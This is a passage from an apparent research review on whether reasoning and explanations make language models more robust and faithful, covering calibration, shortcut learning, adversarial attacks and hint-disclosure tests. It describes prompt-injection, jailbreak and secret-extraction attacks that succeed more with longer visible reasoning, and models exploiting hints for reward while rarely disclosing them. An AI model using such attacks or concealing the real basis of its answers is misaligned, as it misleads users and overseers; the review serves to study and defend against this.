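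Shah, Cogill and colleagues (2025), in *Regularization Through Reasoning*, trained Mistral-7B to rate the quality of conversations, using 10,000 conversations at a time, with and without explanations of the ratings. Explanations lowered the loss on test ratings in all 18 combinations of dataset and quality measure. Without explanations, the loss often began to rise after one pass through the data, a sign of overfitting. Some sequences of random words also helped if they shared vocabulary with the real explanations.

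That seems to conflict with the finding that a content-free sentence didn't help, but the shared vocabulary may explain the difference. Alderete and colleagues describe earlier work by Wadhwa and colleagues, which found that shuffling the words within each explanation preserved most of the gain in accuracy. So relevant words may be enough, even when their order explains nothing. However, lower loss on ordinary items is not evidence of robustness to spurious cues.

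In *Self-Rationalization in the Wild*, Yang, Glockner and colleagues (2025) covered far more test data. They trained T5-large and OLMo-7B to give a label followed by an explanation, and tested them on 19 datasets from other sources, including HANS. T5-large did about as well when trained on a small number of examples as on the full training set. Models that labelled more accurately also tended to write better explanations. But the baselines had also learned to write explanations, so the comparison can't show whether explanations made the labels more robust.

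Writing an explanation before answering can make even a recent model much less accurate. *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction* (2026) compares models trained to predict the risk of dementia, either directly or after writing a rationale. It scores them by the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who develops the disease than to one who doesn't. The average was 0.734 for direct prediction and about 0.60 with rationales, while guessing would give 0.5. Starting from a model built for reasoning did not remove the gap. Dementia risk may depend on many weak signs that no short argument can combine well, so an answer based on such an argument would lose information. The models were tested on ordinary cases, so the results show a loss of accuracy, not specifically of robustness.

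## Experiments with models that reason before answering

A chain of thought comes before the answer, so it may help produce that answer, unlike the justifications people often give after making a decision. Its content can help, as when a model writes that 17 × 6 is 102 and uses the 102 in its next step. The extra computation can also help, regardless of the content. A language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation per token, so a model that writes 500 tokens before answering does far more computation than one that answers immediately.

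Reasoning before answering can make a model more robust even if the text explains nothing to a reader. The gain may come from the computation and not from learning to explain, and the reasoning may not describe how the model reached its answer. The most informative experiments therefore compare models with and without reasoning and also test whether the content of the reasoning matters.

Several of the experiments use reasoning models, which are language models trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. Developers usually train them with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model when its output scores well.

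### Expected calibration error

Reasoning can change how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, as well as the accuracy itself. The usual measure of the mismatch is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort *N* answers into bins by the model's confidence, then compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that are right:

ECE = Σ (*n*ₘ / *N*) · |accuracy in bin *m* − average confidence in bin *m*|, summed over the bins

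Here *n*ₘ is the number of answers in bin *m*. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, which fall into three bins:

| Confidence | Answers | Average confidence | Accuracy | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | 20 | 30% | 40% | 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.02 |
| 33% to 67% | 30 | 60% | 50% | 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.03 |
| Above 67% | 50 | 90% | 70% | 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.10 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.15, and most of it comes from answers the model was too sure of. An inaccurate model can still have a low ECE. For example, a model that guesses on yes-or-no questions and always reports 50% confidence has an ECE close to zero.

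### Accuracy and calibration on 18 tasks

Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B, a 2023 model with 7 billion parameters, in two ways on each of 18 datasets. One version learned to give only the answer, and the other learned to write a rationale first. GPT-3.5 wrote the rationales, and the researchers kept only those that led to the right answer. To measure confidence, they sampled ten answers to each question and took the most common one as the model's answer. If seven of the ten samples gave that answer, the confidence was 70%.

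Accuracy was lower with rationales on 11 of the 18 datasets, but calibration was better on 12. Rationales raised accuracy most on four sets of mathematics problems, by more than 40 points. Calibration improved most on the same four sets and on a set of difficult science questions. Across these five, the expected calibration error (ECE) averaged 0.506 after training on answers alone and 0.059 after training with rationales. Before any fine-tuning, it averaged 0.122 without rationales and 0.105 with them. Training with rationales therefore prevented the severe overconfidence that training on answers alone had caused.

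Across all 18 datasets, gains in accuracy and calibration had a correlation of 0.97. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the tasks, but it also follows partly from how ECE is calculated. If a model is overconfident in every bin, its ECE is its average confidence minus its accuracy, so each extra point of accuracy lowers the ECE by 0.01 unless confidence also changes. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy rose by 50.9 points and the ECE fell by 0.544. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence fell by about 3.5 points, and nearly all of the improvement in calibration came from higher accuracy.

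The two measures part where rationales do a little harm. Since accuracy failed to fall on only seven datasets, at least five of the 12 improvements in calibration must have come with lower accuracy. The line that Zhu and colleagues fitted to their results gives the same picture:

reduction in ECE = 0.75 × gain in accuracy + 0.046

On this line, calibration can improve even when accuracy on a task falls by up to 6 points. When accuracy falls further, calibration usually worsens too. When the task was to recognize whether two questions meant the same thing, rationales lowered accuracy by 9.2 points and raised the expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.032.

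Zhu and colleagues point out that training on answers alone can keep lowering the loss by making the model surer of answers it already gets right. This pressure is weaker when most of the text is rationale, because the answer then has little weight in the loss. That small weight can reduce accuracy but would protect calibration, which may explain why the less accurate model is better calibrated. The method of measuring confidence may also contribute, because each of the ten sampled answers follows its own rationale, and the measured confidence falls if the rationales disagree.

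The evidence that rationales help more on harder tasks is mixed. Rationales helped most where the answer-only model had done worst (a correlation of 0.93), but a model with low accuracy also has more room to improve. A more independent sign of difficulty is the length of the rationales LLaMA-2 wrote before fine-tuning, which predicted the gain moderately well (0.71). The length of GPT-3.5's rationales did not predict the gain at all.

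### Content or computation

To find out why rationales lowered accuracy, Zhu and colleagues took three of the affected datasets and replaced each rationale with 32 to 55 meaningless placeholder tokens. Accuracy returned to about the level of the answer-only model. The content of the rationales therefore caused the harm, and the extra computation from the added tokens neither hurt nor helped on these tasks. They did not repeat the test on the mathematics problems, where they could have measured how much of the gain came from computation alone. It would be surprising if placeholders could replace written intermediate results in a long calculation, but this experiment doesn't rule it out.

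They also examined 100 items that the answer-only model got right and the model with rationales got wrong. The rationale was illogical in 57, missed the point in 18, and merely repeated the question in 23. The answer contradicted the rationale in only two. For example, one news item reported that Sun Microsystems had postponed a user conference. The rationale focused on the company's decision, and the model classified the item as business instead of science and technology. Such errors are to be expected if a model bases its answer on its rationale.

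All of these tests used ordinary items, so they tell us about accuracy and calibration but not about reliance on spurious cues.

### A shortcut in stories about beliefs

In *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) trained models on theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, want or intend. They trained both on data with spurious cues and on data they considered clean. In a typical story, someone moves an object while another character is out of the room, and the model has to say where that character thinks the object is. Harder questions are about what one character thinks another thinks, and so on through several people.

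Zhong and colleagues became suspicious when a model did better on the harder questions in the Hi-ToM dataset. A simple rule explained the result. The answer is nearly always where the object was when the first person named in the question left the scene. Following this rule gives the right answer to 95% of all the questions and 99% of the hardest ones. They then checked eight theory-of-mind datasets by asking a language model to propose such rules and by testing whether wording predicted the answers. They found shortcuts in four of the eight.

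The researchers trained the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 in three ways. Supervised training taught the models to reproduce the right answers without reasoning. Reinforcement learning rewarded them for right answers, either with or without reasoning. The table gives accuracy after training on ExploreToM, one of the datasets with shortcuts. Hi-ToM is the test from another source.

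| Training | 3B, ExploreToM | 3B, Hi-ToM | 7B, ExploreToM | 7B, Hi-ToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.5 | 38.5 | 62.0 | 43.6 |
| Supervised, no reasoning | 96.4 | 32.5 | 95.8 | 34.2 |
| Reinforcement, no reasoning | 95.8 | 32.0 | 96.1 | 34.0 |
| Reinforcement, with reasoning | 93.2 | 31.3 | 94.3 | 35.3 |

All three methods brought the models above 93% on the training source but made them worse than untrained models on the other source, and reasoning did not prevent this drop. Hi-ToM is an awkward test because it has a strong shortcut of its own, but these models had not learned that shortcut either.

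In Ludan and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, training on human explanations had protected GPT-3 against some planted cues. This may be because GPT-3 had to reproduce what people wrote, whereas the reward here depended only on the final answer and the output's format. A chain of thought that reached the answer by a shortcut therefore earned as much reward as a sound one.

Reasoning did help on clean data. These are the results for OpenToM, a set of questions about short narratives. First-order questions are about what a character thinks, and second-order questions are about what one character thinks another thinks.

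| Training | 3B, all questions | 7B, all questions | 7B, first-order | 7B, second-order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6 | 46.4 | 50.7 | 45.7 |
| Supervised, no reasoning | 77.4 | 83.1 | 95.0 | 77.3 |
| Reinforcement, no reasoning | 60.1 | 78.7 | 92.7 | 79.0 |
| Reinforcement, with reasoning | 83.0 | 89.1 | 95.0 | 87.7 |

The only fair test of reasoning here compares the two versions trained with reinforcement learning. In that comparison, reasoning raised the 7B model's score by 10.4 points. More than half of that gain came from one of the seven kinds of question, which asks about a character's attitude to an event. The model scored 76% on these questions with reasoning and 36% without. On the other six kinds, the average gain was 5.5 points. On ToMATO, a dataset of conversations, reasoning added about 3 points.

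Zhong and colleagues also tested the 7B models on material that differed from their training data:

| Test | No training | Supervised, no reasoning | Reinforcement, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on OpenToM, tested on ToMATO | 67.5 | 56.8 | 70.4 |
| Trained on OpenToM, tested on ExploreToM | 62.0 | 63.5 | 71.0 |
| Trained on first-order, tested on second-order (OpenToM) | 45.7 | 65.3 | 74.3 |
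| Trained on first-order, tested on second-order (ToMATO) | 62.2 | 81.7 | 84.8 |
| Stories and video moved to five new settings | 47.8 | 67.0 | 80.9 |
| OpenToM stories edited to reverse the answer | 46.0 | 66.0 | 81.2 |
| ToMATO conversations edited to reverse the answer | 68.0 | 73.8 | 85.3 |

(The paper prints 68.99 as the supervised average for the new settings, but its five scores average 66.99.)

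The edited stories come closest to testing robustness to spurious cues. The researchers made a small change, such as replacing "like" with "dislike", that reversed the correct answer. The supervised model's accuracy on OpenToM fell by 17.1 points, and the reasoning model's fell by 7.9. The reasoning model also scored higher on the edited stories, so it was more robust by both measures.

But these comparisons change both the training method and the use of reasoning, because the supervised model did not reason and the reasoning model was trained with reinforcement learning. The tests of transfer and editing omit the model trained with reinforcement learning but no reasoning. The main comparisons include no model with supervised training on written reasoning, which would be the closest match to the earlier experiments with written explanations. The study supports combining reasoning with reinforcement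 learning on clean data, but it can't show how much reasoning contributes to robustness by itself.

Zhong and colleagues also tested whether the content of the reasoning was useful. They took the trained 7B model's reasoning, removed the final answer, and gave the rest to the untrained model along with the question. The untrained model's accuracy rose from 46.4% to 74.7% on OpenToM and from 67.5% to 82.0% on ToMATO. The text evidently contained useful information, so the gains did not come from computation alone. It is harder to tell how useful the text was as an explanation, because the conclusion often appears in the reasoning before the final answer, and the untrained model may sometimes have just copied it.

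### Noisy reasoning from a larger model

Developers often train a small model on reasoning written by a larger one, a method called distillation. They usually keep any reasoning that ends in the right answer, even if some of the steps are irrelevant or wrong. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations Between Question and Answer via Chain-of-Thought Correctness Perception Distillation*, Xie, Yao and colleagues (2025) argue that these flawed examples teach the small model to connect the question directly with the answer and pay little attention to the reasoning between them.

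They propose two remedies. The small model learns to answer after correct reasoning and, as a separate task, to rewrite incorrect reasoning. Training also gives less weight to an example when this quantity is large:

*L*(reasoning) + *L*(answer) + |*L*(reasoning) − *L*(answer)|

The third term is meant to detect reasoning that doesn't fit the answer. But the whole expression equals twice the larger of the two losses, so an example gets less weight whenever either the reasoning or the answer is hard to predict. This could hurt robustness. If a model has already learned a spurious cue, examples that contradict the cue have a high answer loss, so the method would give less weight to the examples that could correct the model.

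GPT-3.5 wrote the reasoning, and two 7-billion-parameter models learned from it. The table gives accuracy on the question collection used for training and average accuracy on four others. The cascaded method is an earlier one that trains models on the reasoning and the answer in separate steps.

| Training method | LLaMA-2, same source | LLaMA-2, other sources | Mistral, same source | Mistral, other sources |
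|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard distillation | 58.5 | 40.7 | 72.5 | 48.9 |
| Cascaded | 60.2 | 47.3 | 70.5 | 59.4 |
| Both remedies | 69.8 | 48.7 | 75.2 | 57.7 |

Both remedies together beat standard distillation by 8 or 9 points on questions from other sources, but they did not consistently beat the cascaded method. The gain over standard distillation is good evidence that the way a model learns from reasoning affects how well it generalizes. All of the trained models compared here had learned to write reasoning, so there is no comparison with a model trained on answers alone. The idea that noisy reasoning strengthens spurious cues is plausible, but these scores test it only indirectly, because the other collections contain different kinds of questions, not questions on which a known cue misleads.

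### Longer reasoning under attack

In most experiments on attacks, researchers take a trained reasoning model and vary how long it reasons. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) did this with OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*. They had not trained the models to resist the attacks or described the attacks to them.

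In one set of tests, the model had to solve arithmetic problems while ignoring a marked passage in which an attacker tried to make it give a wrong answer, such as 42. In another, it had to answer a question using a web page that contained planted instructions. In most settings, the attacks' success rate fell toward zero as the model reasoned for longer. Longer reasoning also tends to improve performance on ordinary tasks, so developers did not have to give up accuracy for robustness, as they often do with adversarial training.

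Forty people also tried to get o1-preview to break its content rules. They did not know which of five levels of reasoning it was using. The researchers counted how many attempts each successful attack took, then tried 80 attacks that had worked at other levels.

| Measure | Level 1 (shortest) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 (longest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
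| Attacks from other levels that worked | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

With 80 attacks, each percentage has a standard error of about 4 to 5 points. The difference between the shortest and longest reasoning is probably real, but the top three levels are indistinguishable on this measure. At the longest level, roughly one in five of these attacks still worked.

The benefit also had several exceptions:

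- Longer reasoning did little when the rules were ambiguous. On requests for harmful information, an automated attacker could usually find a wording that did not clearly break a rule. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the model's rules and the program that graded its responses.
- Some attacks first became more successful as reasoning increased. A model told to multiply the right answer by seven needs enough computation to do it, so very short reasoning can make the attack fail by accident.
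- Attacks that caused the model to reason less were often more successful than standard ones, especially against o1-mini.
- Unusually long reasoning was a bad sign. At every level but the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning than in typical cases.

In the last exception, the extra reasoning may not have caused the failures, since a confusing attack might both lengthen the reasoning and make the model fail. But even if asking for more reasoning helps on average, a long chain of thought in a particular case isn't a reason to trust the answer.

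Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated the comparison with 12 open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. They controlled the length of the reasoning by cutting it off at a limit or by adding the word "Wait" when a model stopped early. When they judged only the final answer, longer reasoning helped or did no harm. As the limit rose from 100 to 16,000 tokens, the share of planted instructions that one model, QwQ-32B, ignored rose from about 35% to about 75%, and the share of the time it protected a secret in its instructions rose from about 60% to about 80%. Refusals of harmful requests hardly changed.

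Both studies varied only the amount of reasoning, in models that had already learned to reason, so neither compares models trained with and without rationales. The results are evidence that computation before the answer can improve adversarial robustness, but not that learning to explain does.

### Rules and the reasons for them

Longer reasoning helped most when the model had a clear rule to apply. Wu and colleagues think their models resisted planted instructions because the prompt explicitly told them to, and that more reasoning let them notice and follow that rule. Zaremba and colleagues likewise say that a model must be able to tell instructions from data and know a clear set of rules before reasoning can help it apply them.

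Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in 2024, trains a model on the text of its safety rules and teaches it to reason about them before answering. A developer could also train the model on the purposes of the rules, which in principle should help most in ambiguous cases. One test question was how people in earlier years had plagiarized academic work without detection. A rule against helping people plagiarize does not clearly cover a question about the past, but the rule's purpose might settle it, because the answer would be just as useful to someone who wants to cheat now.

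To show that the reasons caused any improvement, a developer would need a control model trained on the same requests and approved responses, but without the reasons. Otherwise the improvement could come from the additional safety examples, or from the extra computation when the model reasons. The tests of longer reasoning had no such control. Alderete and colleagues did include one when they tested a small classifier of unsafe requests, and the classifier improved when it learned to add a reason to its verdict. But each reason explained an individual verdict and came after it, so the result doesn't show that a model trained to reason about its rules before responding would also benefit.

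### When the model misreads the input

Longer reasoning helped less when Zaremba and colleagues tested a version of o1 on altered images. In *Get Rich or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) report that the attacks still succeeded on 39% of the images with the longest reasoning, down from 46% originally. They propose the Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis, which is that extra computation helps more when the components of the attacked input resemble the model's training data. If so, a model that is already fairly robust should gain more from reasoning than a fragile one.

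The test used 200 images that other researchers had altered to cause errors in image models. Each model chose a label from a list, either directly or after a chain of thought. The three versions of LLaVA chose from 30 labels, and the two larger models chose from 1,000.

| Model | Adversarial training | Clean, direct | Clean, reasoning | Attacked, direct | Attacked, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
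| LLaVA-v1.5 | None | 69.5 | 82.0 | 38.0 | 44.5 |
| FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 | Light | 61.5 | 71.0 | 56.0 | 65.5 |
| Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5 | Extensive | 62.0 | 72.5 | 62.0 | 73.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-72B | None | 57.0 | 67.5 | 13.0 | 18.0 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | None | 63.5 | 68.5 | 27.0 | 27.5 |

Reasoning helped the models with adversarial training as much on attacked images as on clean ones, but it helped the other models less on attacked images than on clean ones. The contrast among the LLaVA models is weak evidence because the test had only 200 images, so a gain of 6.5 points is 13 images and a gain of 9.5 points is 19. The two larger models support the hypothesis better. Llama gained 10 correct answers on clean images and only one on attacked images, while Qwen gained 21 on clean images and 10 on attacked images.

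In all of these tests, adversarial training mattered more than reasoning. The ordinary LLaVA model with reasoning got 44.5% of attacked images right, while the most robust version got 62% without it. But on clean images with reasoning, the most robust version scored 72.5%, compared with 82.0% for the ordinary model.

McDonald and colleagues also tried extra computation without a chain of thought. They told the models to trust a written description if it conflicted with the image, repeated the description up to five times, and counted how many rounds of optimization a strong attack needed to change the answer. For the most robust model, the average rose from 25.4 rounds without the description to 50.8 with one copy and 63.2 with five, with standard errors of 8 to 10 rounds. For ordinary LLaVA, it rose only from 6.2 without the description to 7.4 with five copies. Most of the robust model's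 gain came from adding the instruction and the first copy of the description, so this is only weak evidence that extra computation itself helps.

Reasoning may help little when a model misperceives the image. A 20-billion-parameter version of InternVL 3.5 gained little from thousands of tokens of reasoning until researchers made its image-processing component more robust. Given an attacked image of a weevil, a beetle with a long snout, the robust version mentioned the snout 28 times in its reasoning. The original version mentioned it four times, said it was absent and gave a wrong answer.

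The simplest explanation is that a chain of thought can use only the information it receives. If the attack has already distorted that information, more reasoning builds on the distortion. Text attacks like those in the arithmetic tests leave the words readable, so the model can still recognize an instruction and ignore it. The hypothesis goes further and is hard to test, because nobody has an independent measure of how closely the components of an input resemble the training data. McDonald and colleagues use adversarial training and attack size as substitutes.

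### When the attacker can read the reasoning

The attack results above count only the final answer. Wu and colleagues also examined the reasoning, and counted a failure whenever it contained content the model should not have produced, regardless of the final answer. On this measure, longer reasoning made all three kinds of attack more successful. As the reasoning limit rose from 100 to 16,000 tokens, one 14-billion-parameter model's robustness to planted instructions fell from about 90% to below 20%, and its protection of secrets fell by about 60 points. The models' robustness to harmful requests generally fell by 20 to 40 points.

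They offer a simple argument for the reversal. If every token has at least a probability *p* of revealing something harmful, the probability that a chain of *L* tokens reveals it is

P(leak) ≥ 1 − (1 − *p*)^*L*

With *p* at one in 10,000, the chance of a failure is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. The risk per token may not be constant in real models. Part of the reversal also comes from how failures are counted, because a secret that appears in the first 100 tokens is still there after 16,000, so continuing a given text can never remove a failure. Longer reasoning can still keep a failure out of the final answer, because the model can detect a mistake in its reasoning and leave it out.

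How much the reversal matters depends on what the attacker wants, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. An attacker who plants an instruction usually wants to change the final answer or action, so the attack fails if the model considers the instruction and then rejects it, even though the reasoning may count as a failure on Wu and colleagues' measure. When the attacker wants secret or dangerous information, a leak in the visible reasoning does as much damage as a leak in the answer.

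Hiding the reasoning does not remove the risk entirely. Some models can call outside programs while they reason, and a harmful call takes effect even if no one sees the text. Wu and colleagues simulated this by telling open models that they could make such calls in their reasoning. For one model, robustness fell from 100% to about 87% as the limit on reasoning rose from 100 to 8,000 tokens. They also describe a public competition in which people tried to extract the hidden reasoning of o1-preview and o1-mini. Participants succeeded at least ten times against each model in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

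### Showing users the reasoning

If users can read the reasoning, so can an attacker who is a user. This creates a conflict between openness and robustness, because the attacker can use what the reasoning reveals. Ross and colleagues studied a different conflict, in which training on explanations made the answers themselves less robust.

The conflict depends on who the attacker is. When a model reads a web page for an innocent user and someone else has planted an instruction in the page, showing the user the model's reasoning might alert them to the instruction. It also gives the attacker nothing, provided the attacker can't see the user's screen. If the user is the attacker, showing the reasoning can reveal a confidential instruction or the details of a dangerous procedure. A developer therefore has a stronger case for showing reasoning in a tool for a company's own staff than in a public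 chatbot whose instructions contain secrets.

Developers can reduce the conflict by keeping passwords and other secrets out of the model's input. This doesn't help with dangerous knowledge that the model learned in training, so developers may still have to filter the reasoning before they show it. They could also hide the reasoning and give users a short explanation written after the answer. That would expose less text to an attacker, but users would see a justification instead of the reasoning that came before the answer.

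## Tests of whether explanations match what the model does

A model can withstand every attack described so far and still give false reasons for its answers. Even robust models make mistakes, and people read explanations partly to find those mistakes. If a model is right 95% of the time and its explanations sound equally convincing when it is wrong, they don't help people find the other 5%. A false explanation can also hide a reason that nobody would accept. The judge in Jacovi and Goldberg's example needs to know whether a prediction rests on a defendant's postcode, even if the prediction is accurate and holds up under attack.

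Researchers test explanations by adding a hint to the question, editing the reasoning, or removing a word that is decisive according to the explanation. They then check whether the model's behaviour fits the explanation.

### Planting a hint

Turpin, Michael and colleagues applied the hint test to chains of thought in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. These features changed the models' answers, but the models' reasoning didn't mention them.

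Young's version of the test asks each question twice. Suppose a question asks which of four substances has the highest boiling point, and a model correctly chooses B. The tester then asks again, adding that a Stanford professor of chemistry believes the answer is D. The result depends on the new answer and the reasoning before it:

| Answer with the hint | Reasoning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| B | any | not counted, because the answer stayed the same |
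| C | any | not counted, because the model didn't follow the hint |
| D | gives the professor's opinion as a reason | hint disclosed |
| D | discusses only the chemistry of D | hint not disclosed |

If hints shift 30 of 100 answers to the hinted option, and the reasoning mentions the hint in 12 of those 30, the disclosure rate is 40%.

Some of those 30 answers may have changed by chance, since any added text can change an answer when the model is close to choosing another. If five answers changed to each of the two wrong options that the hint didn't name, about five probably changed to the hinted option by chance too. Subtracting those five would make the rate 12/25, or 48%. Young's formula doesn't correct for these chance changes.

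A high disclosure rate is also limited evidence of faithfulness. A model that mentions a planted hint may still leave out the spurious cues it learned in training, which matter most in ordinary use.

### How often models disclose hints

Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) applied the test to two reasoning models. According to Young, the study added six types of hint to multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. When a hint changed the answer, the model's reasoning disclosed it 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that disclosed it.

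The study also found that using reinforcement learning to reward right answers increased disclosure modestly before the gains levelled off. When training led a model to exploit hints for reward, the model mentioned them less than 2% of the time. If the reward depends only on the answer, a model is not rewarded for mentioning what it based the answer on.

Young gave similar hints to 12 openly available models, using 498 questions. The models' disclosure rates averaged 69.7% and ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The number of parameters a model used hardly predicted its rate. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, almost twice its rate in the Anthropic study. Young's hints were more explicit, and the two studies may also have used different versions of the model and different criteria for disclosure.

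The criteria matter a great deal. Young judged the same reasoning in two ways. One used Claude Sonnet 4 to decide whether the answer depended on the hint. The other accepted any reasoning that contained certain key phrases, such as "professor believes", and sent only the remaining cases to three other models. The table gives the percentage of cases that each method counted as disclosed:

| Hint | Claude Sonnet 4 | Key phrases, then three models |
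|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer before | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| A professor believes this answer | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| Hidden data about the question contain this answer | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorized access | 79.4 | 88.4 |

Young concludes that models are least likely to disclose the first two hints, which apply social pressure. But by the second method, which looks for key phrases, they disclose the professor's opinion most often. That method is too lenient, since a model can mention the professor and then dismiss the opinion, but the ranking of the hints clearly depends on how disclosure is measured.

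All of these hints pointed to wrong answers, and models may disclose helpful hints at a different rate. Young cites a logic-puzzle study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

In a rough keyword count, the models' reasoning mentioned the hint about 87.5% of the time, but their final responses did so only about 28.6% of the time. A user who sees only the final response therefore usually doesn't learn about the hint. Young suggests that models suppress the information. A simpler explanation is that the prompt told them to select one answer, so many wrote little else.

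### What an omission means

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that leaving out a hint doesn't make an explanation false. Any short text must omit most of a large calculation, so the explanation may be accurate but incomplete.

In three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, the hint test classified at least 80% of the relevant chains of thought as unfaithful. These chains were then put through other tests, such as replacing the whole chain with three dots to see whether the answer changed. In many settings, more than 20% of the chains passed this test, and in one setting 60% did. The written reasoning therefore affected some answers even though it didn't mention the hint.

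Both findings can be true of the same answer. The professor's opinion may lead the model to write a one-sided chemistry argument for D, and that argument may then lead it to choose D. In that case the argument affects the answer, but a reader doesn't learn from it why the model argued for D.

Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many chains of thought for each question. With 16 attempts that followed the professor's hint, one model had almost a 90% chance of disclosing it at least once. They take this as a sign of incompleteness, since a model that could never disclose the hint would not improve with more attempts. But if each attempt independently had a 13% chance of disclosing the hint, the chance of at least one disclosure would be

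1 − (1 − 0.13)^16 ≈ 0.89

A user who read one explanation would still miss the hint 87% of the time. More attempts hardly helped when the hint was in hidden data or a visual pattern. The objection is correct that an omission doesn't prove the stated reasons false, but for someone who needs to know whether a model relied on a postcode, an omission can be as misleading as a false reason.

### Editing the reasoning

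In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) changed the model's reasoning instead of the question. They tested a 175-billion-parameter model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. In one test, they cut the reasoning short and asked for an answer. In another, they inserted a mistake and let the model continue.

One question stated that 30% of a population own a television, and that 24% of those own at least four. The model multiplied the two numbers and correctly chose 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in its reasoning, it calculated 6%, which wasn't an option, and chose 4.67%. The model's answer evidently depended on the written calculation.

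The table gives results for four of the question sets. The "changed" columns show roughly the share of answers that differed from the original, averaged over the points where the researchers cut or altered the reasoning.

| Questions | Changed by cutting | Changed by a mistake | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 44% | 52% | 28% | 43% |
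| LogiQA (logic) | 26% | 31% | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 12% | 21% | 68% | 71% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 2% | 7% | 96% | 96% |

On the school science questions, the model was usually right with or without reasoning, so editing the reasoning rarely changed its answer. The reasoning could still be true, since a person can also know an answer at once and then explain it correctly. On the logic questions, the reasoning often changed the answer but barely improved accuracy. Whether reasoning affects the answer is therefore a separate question from whether it is true or useful.

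When Lanham and colleagues replaced the reasoning with dots, the model was no more accurate than when it answered directly. Zhu and colleagues later found much the same with placeholder tokens. Rewording the reasoning left accuracy about the same, so the model wasn't relying on information hidden in the exact wording. Lanham and colleagues say that each test rules out one way reasoning could be unfaithful, but doesn't prove that it is faithful. None of these edits would reveal the professor's influence, because the answer could depend entirely on an argument that the professor's opinion had prompted.

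On most tasks, larger models' answers depended less on their reasoning, probably because larger models can answer more questions without it. A low score on these tests may therefore reflect ability rather than dishonest explanations.

### Removing the decisive word

A shorter explanation allows a simpler test. If a model calls "I hate waking up early" negative and names "hate" as the most important word, researchers can blank out "hate" and check whether the answer changes. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka, 2025) used this test on two models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On short social media posts, only 12% and 14% of the named words changed the answer when blanked out.

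These scores are less damning than they look, because many texts have no single decisive word. In "I hate this awful film", the model may rely on both "hate" and "awful", and removing either one leaves enough evidence for a negative answer. Doi and colleagues' own data suggest how common this is. They measured the influence of each word *w* in a text *x* on the model's answer *y*:

influence of *w* = p(*y* | *x*) − p(*y* | *x* with *w* blanked out)

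Because there are only two possible labels, if blanking out some single word would flip the answer, blanking out the most influential word should flip it too. Blanking out that word flipped the smaller model's answer in 34% of a sample of posts. On the other 66%, no one-word explanation could have passed the test.

The test also penalizes a kind of robustness. A model that uses several clues keeps its answer when one is removed, so fewer of its explanations pass. A survey that relied on this test could therefore find a trade-off between robustness and faithfulness that the test itself created.

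### Training on influential words

Doi and colleagues then tried to improve the explanations through training. For each text, they treated the word that most influenced the model's own answer as the correct explanation. They used it to build three styles of explanation, which named the word, rewrote the text with the word blanked out, or replaced the word to reverse the answer. They trained each model on 50,000 examples of one style, mixed with 10,000 examples from its earlier training data.

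Training improved most of the scores. The table gives the percentage of explanations that passed the test, and the accuracy of the answers, for models trained to name the word:

| Model and task | Passed, before | Passed, after | Accuracy, before | Accuracy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, sentiment | 12.0 | 30.0 | 73.7 | 80.4 |
| 7B, inference | 19.9 | 45.7 | 76.0 | 68.5 |
| 7B, news topics | 24.8 | 19.9 | 75.0 | 53.2 |
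| 13B, sentiment | 14.0 | 25.5 | 71.2 | 78.8 |
| 13B, inference | 17.7 | 29.9 | 81.4 | 65.3 |
| 13B, news topics | 18.5 | 28.1 | 81.5 | 59.7 |

In Doi and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on news topics fell by about 22 points for both models, although they report no significant drop. Across all three styles, accuracy fell by more than 10 points in 6 of 18 comparisons. With about 5,000 test items per task, drops that large can't be due to chance. The training loss was computed only on the explanations, so the answers must have changed through shared parameters.

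The loss of accuracy depended on the style. Training the larger model to blank out or replace the word changed its accuracy on news topics by less than one point, so this kind of training doesn't always cause a large loss. Doi and colleagues didn't test whether the models became more or less robust to spurious cues or attacks.

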